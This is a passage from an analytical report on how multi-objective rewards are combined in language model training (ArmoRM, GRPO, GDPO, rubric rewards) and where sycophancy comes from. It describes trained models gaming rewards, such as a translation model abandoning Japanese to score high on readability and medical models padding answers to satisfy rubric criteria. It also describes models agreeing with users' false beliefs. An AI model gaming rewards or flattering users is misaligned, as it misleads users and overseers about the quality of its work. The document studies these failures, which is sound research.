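A fixed set of weights applies to every prompt, although accuracy matters more in a question about drug doses than in a request for a birthday message. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, addressed this with a reward model called ArmoRM. It scores each answer on 19 criteria, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small second network, the gate, reads the prompt and produces the weights:

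R(x, y) = g₁(x) · r′₁(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) · r′₁₉(x, y)

The weights gₖ(x) are never negative and add up to 1. If the gate gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 for a factual question, Y beats X by 0.70 to 0.36. If it gives accuracy a weight of 0.2 when the user asks for comfort, X beats Y by 0.84 to 0.40.

The r′ are scores corrected for verbosity. Most of the original scores rose with verbosity, and no weight could be negative, so any mixture of them would have rewarded long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each criterion's score, choosing the multiple so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset.

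ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The single-score Bradley–Terry model it was built from scored 83.6, and a far larger model from NVIDIA scored 89.3. These were strong results in mid-2024. The comparison includes no version with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the gate and how much from the richer ratings.

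Learned weights are also harder to inspect. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, any single summary of what ArmoRM rewards would be misleading, because the mixture changes with the prompt. The gate also learns its weights from ordinary comparisons, so if raters chose warm but wrong answers to a certain kind of prompt, it would learn to put more weight on warmth for those prompts.

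### Stated weights and effective weights

Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 make accuracy count for more than twice as much as warmth only if both scores vary by similar amounts. Suppose the accuracy judge gives only middling scores, so that X gets 0.44 instead of 0.2 and Y gets 0.56 instead of 0.8. The weights and the order of the two answers on accuracy are unchanged, but X now wins by 0.61 to 0.48. Y would win only if the weight on accuracy were above 0.85.

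For signals that are uncorrelated with each other, the correlation between one signal and the total is

wᵢσᵢ / √( w₁²σ₁² + w₂²σ₂² + … )

where σᵢ is the signal's standard deviation. With equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5, the first signal has a correlation of 0.20 with the total and the second has 0.98. The second signal almost entirely determines which answers training favours.

The same formula shows that adding an independent signal lowers each existing signal's correlation with the total, even if the existing weights stay the same. A signal on its own has a correlation of 1 with the total. If developers add a second, independent signal with the same weight and spread, the first signal's correlation falls to 1/√2, or 0.71, and it accounts for only half of the variance. With four such signals, each has a correlation of 0.50 with the total, and with ten, 0.32.

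Adding a new signal reduces the old signal's correlation with the total less when the two tend to agree, and more when they conflict. If two signals of equal weight and spread have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, each has a correlation of 0.87 with their total. If the correlation between them is −0.5 instead, each has a correlation of only 0.50 with the total. Accuracy and warmth may well conflict most on prompts where the user is wrong, in which case adding a warmth signal would reduce accuracy's correlation with the total most on those prompts.

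Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove the corresponding result for GRPO's advantages and show an extreme case of it. They trained small models to translate English into Japanese with two rewards, one for faithfulness to the original and one for readability. In the training run they charted, the readability scores varied more than the faithfulness scores. Llama-3.2-3B raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually it stopped using Japanese at all. One output in English scored 0.99 for readability, while a real Japanese translation of the same text scored 0.40. On the test set, average readability rose from 0.67 to 0.90 and faithfulness fell from 0.65 to 0.60. An AI judge preferred the trained model's output to the original model's only 35.6% of the time.

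One remedy is to rescale every signal to the same spread. When Ichihara and colleagues did this within each group of answers, the same model won 68.8% of the comparisons, with faithfulness at 0.66 and readability at 0.69. Ordinary GRPO didn't collapse with two other base models, winning 66.0% and 53.0% of comparisons, but rescaling improved those results too.

Rescaling can also make things worse, because some signals vary little for a good reason. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied AI judges that grade an answer on each criterion by how much more probable they find "yes" than "no". The paper defines a criterion's reward gain, Δₖ, as the average score of answers that actually satisfy it minus the average score of those that don't. The criterion's effective weight is wₖ × Δₖ, where wₖ is its stated weight. With Mistral-7B, a small open model,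 as the judge, the gains averaged about 22 with a standard deviation of about 9, so criteria with equal stated weights had quite different effects.

Fan and colleagues then used the correct labels to give every criterion the same gain. After this change, the judge's total ranked 70.3% of answer groups entirely correctly, down from 75.3%. A criterion with a small gain is often one that the judge can hardly assess, and dividing its scores by that gain magnifies the noise in them.

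Clipping worked better. For each group of answers, the method finds a typical low score and a typical high score across all the criteria, and replaces anything outside that range with the nearer limit. This prevents a single extreme grade from deciding the ranking. With the same judge, clipping raised the share of correct rankings to 77.2%. When Mistral-7B was trained with GRPO using a stronger judge, its score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the raw sum and 52.2 with clipping.

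Fan and colleagues also tested the importance weights supplied with a benchmark. Compared with equal weights, the benchmark's weights lowered the share of correct rankings in four of ten settings and left it unchanged in two, while weights learned from labelled data raised it in nine. However, the test put the benchmark's weights at a disadvantage because it defined the correct ranking by the number of criteria each answer satisfied, which treats all criteria as equally important.

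### How GRPO loses information, and GDPO's repair

GRPO adds another distortion because it rescales the total after adding the rewards. Suppose two automatic checks each give 0 or 1, and GRPO compares two answers to a prompt. In one group the totals are 0 and 1, so the better answer passed one check and the other passed neither. In another group the totals are 0 and 2, so the better answer passed both checks. The normalised advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so training favours the better answer equally strongly in each. (Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation. The formula given earlier in this report would give −1 and 1 in both groups.)

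GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation, reverses the order of the two steps. It normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, with weights if the developers want them:

A = w₁ · (r₁ − m₁) / s₁ + w₂ · (r₂ − m₂) / s₂ + …

where mₖ and sₖ are the group's mean and standard deviation for reward k. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards. In the first group above, the advantages are still −0.71 and 0.71 before that final step, but in the second they become −1.41 and 1.41. Ichihara and colleagues had proposed the same separate normalisation four months earlier, without the batch step.

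GDPO only partly fixes this problem. Suppose three answers score 1, 1 and 0 on one check and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. Every total is 1, so GRPO provides no training signal from the group. Liu and colleagues cite this as a case that GDPO can distinguish, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards cancel exactly, so GDPO provides no signal either.

If X and Y form a group of two, GRPO with equal weights gives the whole advantage to X because its total is slightly higher. Under GDPO, Y's lead on accuracy and X's lead on warmth become gaps of the same size and cancel, so the policy doesn't change. With weights of 0.7 for accuracy and 0.3 for warmth, Y leads by the difference between the weights. GDPO makes the gap on each reward the same size in a group of two, so an accuracy gap of 0.01 counts as much as one of 0.6. Larger groups preserve more of the relative sizes, but GDPO still magnifies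 any reward on which the answers barely differ, which is the problem Fan and colleagues found when they equalised the gains.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tasks with automatic checks. The first was tool calling, in which a model has to pick the right outside program and fill in its inputs in a fixed format. Averaged over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GDPO had 32.8% accuracy and produced the correct format 80.7% of the time, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO. They also tried a simpler fix, leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but accuracy was 29.3% and the model never learned the format.

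In the paper's mathematics experiments, three models were each trained separately with GRPO and GDPO, using one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across five benchmarks, GDPO was more accurate in ten of the fifteen comparisons, GRPO was more accurate in four, and one was a tie. The paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is too strong for accuracy, but GDPO's answers exceeded the length limit less often in every comparison. On AIME, a hard competition exam, all three models became less accurate after training with either method, though their answers were much shorter. DeepSeek-R1-7B's accuracy fell from 55.4% to 50.2% with GRPO and to 53.1% with GDPO.

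With both methods, models satisfied the length check within about 100 training steps but correctness suffered, because writing less is easier than solving the problem. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, which should have corrected this, barely changed how often DeepSeek-R1-7B exceeded the limit on AIME. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25. Normalising each reward separately corrects for differences in spread, but not for one reward being easier to earn than another.

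Counting the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With this gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before training. Changes to the length weight also had steady, predictable effects once the gate was in place.

Other researchers have since used GDPO to train models with several rewards. Examples include *APE* (2026), on improving prompts for image generators, and *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026), on models that search for information. None of this work used conflicting human preferences, such as a wish for warmth and a need for correction.

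### A weighted checklist or one overall grade

A rubric may contain dozens of criteria, and developers can leave the merging to the AI judge. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, compared this with a weighted sum. They had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. In the explicit version, a judge marks each criterion cⱼ as satisfied (1) or not (0), and the reward is

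r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. In the implicit version, the judge read the answer and the whole rubric, including the importance labels, and gave a single grade from 1 to 10.

One of their medical questions shows how the explicit sum can go wrong. The question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The rubric has two essential criteria (using the right formula and recommending a safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one about a pitfall, with weights that add up to 5.3. An answer that meets every criterion except the safe dose scores 4.3 / 5.3, or 0.81. That is higher than the 0.74 for an answer that recommends the safe dose but omits the step-by-step calculation and the patient's data.

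A judge giving an overall grade can treat the missing dose as decisive, but its grade for X or Y doesn't come from a formula. One judge may grade Y higher because a friendly falsehood is useless, while another may prefer X for its tone. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, since explicit weights are easier to interpret but hard to tune. Any bias the judge has towards agreeable answers also affects a single grade without appearing as a weight.

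They trained Qwen2.5-7B with both versions, and the implicit grade gave the strongest results overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, the model trained with it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained with a judge that graded answers from 1 to 10 without a rubric. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, judged answers in both training and evaluation, which may have favoured policies that had adapted to how it grades. In a separate test, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the stated weights contributed little. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

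*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines the weighted sum more closely, with separate measures for what the training rewards and what patients need. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the criteria used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria agreed by physicians and never used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and changed only the reward. An AI judge did the scoring, and the results for the trained models are averages over three runs:

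| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall grade | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

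Training on the weighted sum raised coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. The model wrote four times as much as it had before training. It answered "My baby has a fever" with over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of pairs.

Before training, the experimenters had looked for the cause by editing the model's answers to 300 medical prompts. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. The easy criteria added as much reward as the hard ones, so a policy could get a higher reward by mentioning many things than by making the right decision.

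Grouping changes this incentive. ProRubric, the method that the paper proposes, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation:

R = Σ W_k · (product of the pass marks in group k) / Σ W_k

where W_k is the total weight of the criteria in group k. A passing mention earns nothing if the rest of its group fails. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, which cancels the whole group's credit. Groups can still compensate for one another, but there are far fewer of them than there are criteria.

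All-or-nothing scoring doesn't seem to be essential. A version that gave partial credit for each group of criteria reached 36.3 for appropriateness, almost the same as the strict version, and the single overall grade did equally well. In all of these versions, no criterion earns credit entirely by itself. Very strict scoring also wastes samples in GRPO. When the experimenters merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sampled sets of answers received identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

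Mahmoud and colleagues had earlier found the same reversal and attributed it to rubrics that left out important failures. The controlled comparison shows that the merging rule also contributes. With the criteria's wording unchanged, grouping them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and grading them as a whole recovered nearly 40%. But no version came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1, so incomplete rubrics may well explain part of the remaining loss. Ordinary fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset reached 66.3, higher than training with any of the rewards.

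The result also depends on the field. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. In science, a single overall grade recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric.

### What weights can reach on the trade-off curve

Plotting accuracy on one axis and warmth on the other makes each answer a point. The trade-off curve consists of the points that can't improve on one criterion without losing on the other. Each choice of weights sets the slope of a straight line, and the weighted sum selects the last point the line touches as it moves outward. If the curve bulges outward everywhere, each point on it has weights that select it, but if the curve has a dent, no weights can select the points inside it.

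Suppose a third answer, Z, scores 0.45 for accuracy and 0.6 for warmth. It is more accurate than X and warmer than Y, so neither beats it on both criteria. But it lies just below the straight line between them. At the weight where X and Y tie, both score 0.57 and Z scores 0.52, and at any other weight either X or Y is further ahead of Z. Z has the highest minimum, 0.45, and the highest product, 0.27.

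A policy can, however, mix its answers. One that gives X half the time and Y half the time averages 0.50 for accuracy and 0.65 for warmth, better than Z on both. Mixing fills in every dent, so weighted sums can reach the whole curve of average scores if the policy can take any form. Real training only approximates this, since a network can't represent every possible policy.

But the averages don't show what individual users receive. Half of them get an answer that scores 0.2 for accuracy, and the other half get a cold one. If the starting model gives X, Y and Z equally often, training with β = 50 produces Z only 4% of the time with the tied weights, compared with 80% with the product. A developer who wants every answer to be reasonably accurate and kind therefore needs a rule that penalises imbalance within each answer, because adjusting the weights can't achieve this.

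Changing the weights also moves a policy only along the curve for the criteria developers score. In the medical experiment, the only other set of weights tested left appropriateness and coverage almost unchanged, while using an overall grade for the same criteria raised both. The policy trained on the weighted sum can't have been on the best available curve for those two measures, because appropriateness was not one of the scores it was trained to raise.

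## Where the pressure to agree comes from

Developers rarely include agreement with the user in their scoring criteria. If training rewards agreement anyway, the reward has to come from the preference signals, either because raters choose agreeable answers or because AI judges use rubrics that favour agreeable answers. Most researchers who name a cause attribute it to the raters. Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that models trained on human approval might learn to exploit their raters' mistakes, and Sharma and colleagues later tested that idea on real preference data.

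### What raters' choices reward

They took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite, or closer to the user's beliefs. Each comparison became a number φᵢ, which was +1 if reply A had more of the feature, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were similar. They then fitted

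P(A preferred to B) = σ( α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ )

where αᵢ measures how much feature i counts with raters. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the difference in scores split into named parts.

The formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in pairs it had not been fitted to. A preference model (Anthropic's term for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time. Having more of any one feature changed a reply's chance of winning by at most about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was among the strongest features, and it stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, though an authoritative tone had a larger effect in some of these checks. Truthfulness also helped a reply win.

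This is weaker evidence for sycophancy than it may seem. GPT-4 judged which reply agreed more with the user, so confirming a correct belief counted the same as confirming a false one. Truthfulness was a separate feature, but a formula that only adds up features can't show whether raters like agreement with false claims as much as with true ones.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write replies that convincingly agreed with each one, keeping the one a preference model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored these sycophantic replies higher than corrections that gave no explanation 95% of the time. It usually scored corrections that explained the mistake higher than the sycophantic replies, but on the hardest misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it scored the sycophantic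 reply higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

The crowdworkers didn't hold the beliefs in question and had no internet access, so their errors probably reflect being fooled more than enjoying flattery. The study also used replies selected as the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts, and few ordinary replies are selected this way. Some of the hardest "misconceptions" are also debatable, such as the claim that learning foreign languages improves critical thinking.

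### Optimising against Claude 2's preference model

Claude 2's preference model already combined two signals, human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness. Sharma and colleagues optimised answers against this model and used the SycophancyEval tests to measure biased feedback, answers that shift towards the user's opinion, and answers that repeat the user's mistakes.

During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased. With best-of-N selection from an earlier Claude model, using the same preference model and N up to 32, shifted answers and repeated mistakes decreased. The starting models and prompts also differed, so the method alone may not explain the opposite trends in repeated mistakes. In a separate training run against another preference model, biased feedback and shifted answers increased, and repeated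 mistakes showed no clear trend.

Sharma and colleagues changed only the preference model's input, adding a short exchange before each conversation in which the user asks for accurate answers and tells the assistant to ignore the user's own opinions or mistakes. Best-of-N selection consistently produced less sycophantic answers with this exchange than without it. The preference model could therefore have rewarded truthfulness more than it ordinarily did.

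One experiment started with a model instructed to be sycophantic and used an ordinary preference model to select the best of 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic. A judge that always preferred a truthful reply would have cut this to about 25%, the cases where none of the 4,096 replies was truthful.

The strongest finding is that reinforcement learning failed to remove sycophancy from Claude 2. The model was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues concluded that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning had probably contributed. They argued that a preference model that strongly penalized sycophancy would have trained it away.

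### Three datasets and three kinds of rater

In the Meta study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated claims that deserved agreement from those that did not, a distinction missing from the regression. They sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three preference datasets and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, leaving 41,783 graded instances. An AI grader labelled the validity of each claim and rated how agreeable each reply was on the seven-step scale used in SycoDrift.

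The margin in the table is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
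| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, for a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

Much of this preference was for warranted agreement. When the user made a valid factual claim, the margin was +14.5 points in HH-RLHF, +14.2 in Chatbot Arena and +4.1 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that raters generally like flattery and models learn it from them. But they warn that a dataset full of valid claims may favor agreement for good reasons and still teach a model that agreement in general is rewarded.

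Their conclusion fits Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. For invalid moral and interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena annotators preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, well above the margin for valid facts. The margin was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, while Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply, by 2.3 points. The Chatbot Arena figure may be imprecise, since the paper reports only that each such category has more than 100 comparisons.

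The grader also marked each reply for inappropriate agreement, meaning that it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. In 80% to 87% of comparisons, both replies had this fault or neither did, which is why the overall effect looks small. When only one reply had the fault, raters picked that reply 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50%, the rate expected by chance, in Community Alignment.

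Raters were much better at rejecting replies with the opposite fault, which is strongly challenging a valid claim. When only one reply did this, raters chose it 41% of the time in HH-RLHF, 26% in Chatbot Arena and 39% in Community Alignment. A policy trained on such choices could learn that disagreeing risks a lower reward and that agreeing carries little risk, even if no rater wanted flattery.

The preference for agreeable replies was also generally stronger when users seemed defensive or treated the matter as settled. For valid claims, Chatbot Arena voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 21.8 points with such users and by 13.4 points with users who invited criticism. When users who invited criticism made invalid claims, voters preferred the less agreeable reply by 3.5 points.

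The datasets differed even on high-stakes claims, where being wrong could do serious harm. From low-stakes to high-stakes claims, the margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF but rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena.

One plausible reason for these differences is the rater's role. A Chatbot Arena voter has usually written the prompt and may hold the belief that the reply challenges. An HH-RLHF crowdworker only plays the part of such a user, and a Community Alignment annotator takes part in a project about differing values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that these roles lead to different judgements, so a measured preference depends on who answers, what they see and what they are asked.

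The study can't separate the effect of the rater's role from other differences between the datasets. Community Alignment has more conversations about morality and self-image, while Chatbot Arena has more invalid claims and more defensive users. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena comparison also usually come from different models, so voters may be choosing a better model that happens to be more agreeable.

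Language doesn't seem to explain the small margin in Community Alignment, since it was only +0.7 points in the English conversations. Annotators in the United States still showed the problem on invalid factual claims, where the margin was +10.1 points across 375 comparisons, but the margin was −14.2 points on contested claims about the user's own character.

The grading also adds uncertainty. The default grader flagged inappropriate agreement in 42.1% of replies, while another flagged only 30.6% of the same replies. Still, the overall margin was positive in every dataset with all three graders that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried. They also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred than in rejected replies across four datasets.

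Developers could use these results to choose raters more carefully or give more weight to comparisons in which the user needed correcting. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on the labels, so they didn't test whether either change would produce a less sycophantic model.

### Rubrics that reward agreement without naming it

Researchers trained models against AI judges to test whether a rubric for an apparently good quality, such as empathy, could accidentally reward sycophancy.

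Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values drawn from an Anthropic study of real conversations with an AI assistant. An AI model rated how easily each value could encourage sycophancy if a judge gave it too much weight. For the 200 leading candidates, the same model predicted how a judge devoted to that value would choose between a sycophantic and an appropriate reply in 20 scenarios. The researchers chose the final 20 values from the candidates for which the model most often predicted the sycophantic choice.

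Claude Opus, an Anthropic model, then wrote a rubric for each value. The model's instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but many of the rubrics defined a virtue as a form of agreement. The social harmony rubric favoured replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", and the courtesy rubric favoured replies that never contradict the user. Each value also had a "suppressed" rubric that rewarded its opposite, usually accuracy and a willingness to correct.

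They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, on each of the 40 rubrics. They used GRPO, and an AI judge scored replies from 1 to 5 under the rubric. After 1,000 steps, a different grader scored each model on SycoDrift.

Models trained with the emphasised rubrics agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time on average, compared with 36.93% for the suppressed rubrics and 37.89% for a judge with no particular value. Every emphasised rubric produced more inappropriate agreement than its suppressed partner. These were the five largest gaps:

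| Value | What the emphasised rubric rewarded | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supportiveness | Validating the user's views without expressing doubt | 5.98 |
| Narrative integrity | Accepting the user's account without offering other interpretations | 4.66 |
| Social harmony | Finding common ground and avoiding contentious corrections | 3.97 |
| Responsiveness | Doing exactly what the user asked, without caveats or corrections | 3.73 |
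| User compliance | Agreeing with the user and never pushing back | 3.73 |

The average gap grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. It had not levelled off, so longer training might have widened it further.

These effects are small, given that some of the rubrics included explicit instructions to punish disagreement. The headline gap is also between two opposite instructions. Relative to the neutral judge, the emphasised rubrics raised inappropriate agreement by only 2.0 points, and the suppressed ones lowered it by 1.0. In the same paper, putting a matching user profile before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7.0 points on average across 14 models.

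Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values that were likely to cause sycophancy, so the result doesn't show how often ordinary rubrics cause it. To check, they repeated the experiment with 20 randomly chosen values. This time, emphasising some values increased inappropriate agreement and emphasising others reduced it. It rose with "context-awareness", whose rubric called for replies that fit the user's evident worldview, and fell with "data responsibility", whose rubric called for replies that correct factual errors even under pressure from the user.

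The wording of a rubric therefore seems to matter more than whether the value it describes sounds kind. A rubric for supportiveness could have rewarded honest encouragement, but the one Claude Opus wrote rewarded validation and penalised replies that challenged the user. Developers increasingly let language models write their rubrics, as Gunjal and colleagues did for medical questions, and they may not notice a phrase that penalises challenging the user among thousands of criteria. Each model in this experiment was trained on only one rubric. If the same phrase were one criterion among many, its effect would depend on its weight.

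Warmth may be a harder case, because a rubric can reward it without mentioning disagreement. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) reported their findings on warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the work as evidence of a tension between a pleasant manner and reliable information. If warmth alone can increase sycophancy, removing phrases such as "never push back" from a rubric won't be enough to prevent it. A developer who raises the weight on warmth would also need to check whether accuracy has fallen, even if no criterion mentions agreement.

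### How much sycophancy comes before preference tuning

All this evidence concerns signals that developers use late in training. Yang and colleagues asked how sycophantic models are by then. They tested SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training.

They ran three tests on every copy. The factual test was SycEval's regressive rate, which counts only correct answers that a model abandons when challenged. The opinion test, from earlier work by Perez and colleagues, described a user's background and beliefs and asked the model to choose between two positions, so a score of 50% is neutral. The social test averaged several ELEPHANT scores. All figures are percentages, and higher means more sycophantic:

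| Test | Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
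| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. Across all nine, the average change was about +0.3 points. OLMo 3 became more sycophantic on every test, while SmolLM3 did so on none.

Supervised fine-tuning made a much larger difference. It raised the social scores by 27 to 35 points and the opinion scores by 8 to 20, but lowered the factual scores by 8 to 18. So only the social and opinion tests provide evidence that fine-tuning creates sycophancy. On the factual test, the models were most likely to give up a correct answer before fine-tuning.

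Mid-training, an intermediate stage before supervised fine-tuning, also matters. SmolLM3's mid-training used reasoning examples. After this stage, the model sided with the user's opinion 96.1% of the time but abandoned a correct answer in only 24.5% of cases. Supervised fine-tuning then raised the second rate to 53.4%.

The large increase on the social test is the hardest to interpret. Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond considerately, and ELEPHANT counts even deserved sympathy as sycophancy, so some of the increase is probably ordinary courtesy.

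The paper's main summary figure also overstates how much sycophancy was present before preference tuning. Yang and colleagues report that every model's score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of its score after preference tuning, but a neutral model would score 50% on the opinion test. Measured from that baseline, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its later tendency to side with the user after supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning supplied a noticeable part of the rest.

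OLMo 3's largest late increase came after preference tuning, when its opinion score rose from 81.8% to 93.5% during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Automatic checks normally supply the reward in this stage. If no rater judged these answers, raters' preference for agreement can't directly explain the increase. A signal can change how a model treats users' opinions even when it is supposed to measure something else.

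### Traces of sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also looked for the source in the training data. For each model, they measured the difference in internal activity between answers that agreed with the user and answers that didn't, and averaged it over 450 questions to get a "sycophancy direction". They then scored a sample of training examples by how strongly each one activated that direction.

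Supervised and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. The supervised data scored higher in Tülu 3, and the preference data scored higher in OLMo 3. But models trained on 7 to 43 times as many examples during supervised fine-tuning as during preference training, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family were supervised. Yang and colleagues infer that models get most of their exposure to sycophancy during supervised fine-tuning.

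The highest-scoring data give reason to doubt this measure, because the direction may partly track friendly writing about people. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, the top datasets consisted of math word problems about people, such as a Mr. Johnson who takes his children to the pool or weighs his cows. High-scoring examples often had named characters and cheerful words such as "glad" and "fun".

Another check worked for only two of the models. Pushing the models' internal activity along the direction raised an AI judge's sycophancy score, on a scale from 0 to 100, by 26.5 points for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for OLMo 3, which is well within the margin of error. Counting examples is a rough guide, since one preference comparison may change a model more or less than one example answer does.

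The same analysis contains some evidence for the view that Yang and colleagues oppose. In all three families, chosen answers scored higher on the sycophancy direction than rejected ones, so the preference data favoured whatever that direction measures, even where the models' test scores fell.

### Whether the accounts conflict

The studies agree on more than the title *Don't Blame The Preferences* suggests. Sharma and colleagues already believed that earlier training stages contributed to sycophancy, and Yang and colleagues accept that preference tuning may add to it. They differ mainly over how much preference tuning adds, and they studied different ways it could do so.

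Labels that favor agreement don't necessarily make a model more sycophantic, because they also reward truthful and well-explained answers. A model that abandons half its correct answers can gain a lot by giving such answers. This may be why factual sycophancy fell during preference tuning in two of the three open models, and why some kinds of sycophancy fell when Sharma and colleagues used best-of-N selection. On the opinion test, SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8% of the time before preference tuning, so there was little room for an increase.

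The training method may matter too. The three open models were trained with direct preference optimisation or a related method, which adjusts the policy to favour chosen over rejected answers without a separate reward model. Claude 2 was trained with reinforcement learning against a preference model, which scored new answers generated during training. A policy trained this way can learn to give agreeable answers that score higher than any in the original comparisons, and a slight bias can grow under strong optimisation.

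A small preference in the labels can grow during training. If two replies differed only in wrongful agreement, the 58% preference for it in HH-RLHF would give the agreeing reply a lead of about 0.32 in a Bradley–Terry reward. Training would multiply the odds of wrongful agreement by exp(β × 0.32), where a larger β means stronger optimisation. That is a factor of about 1.4 for β = 1 and about 5 for β = 5. These figures aren't a forecast, because real replies differ in many other ways.

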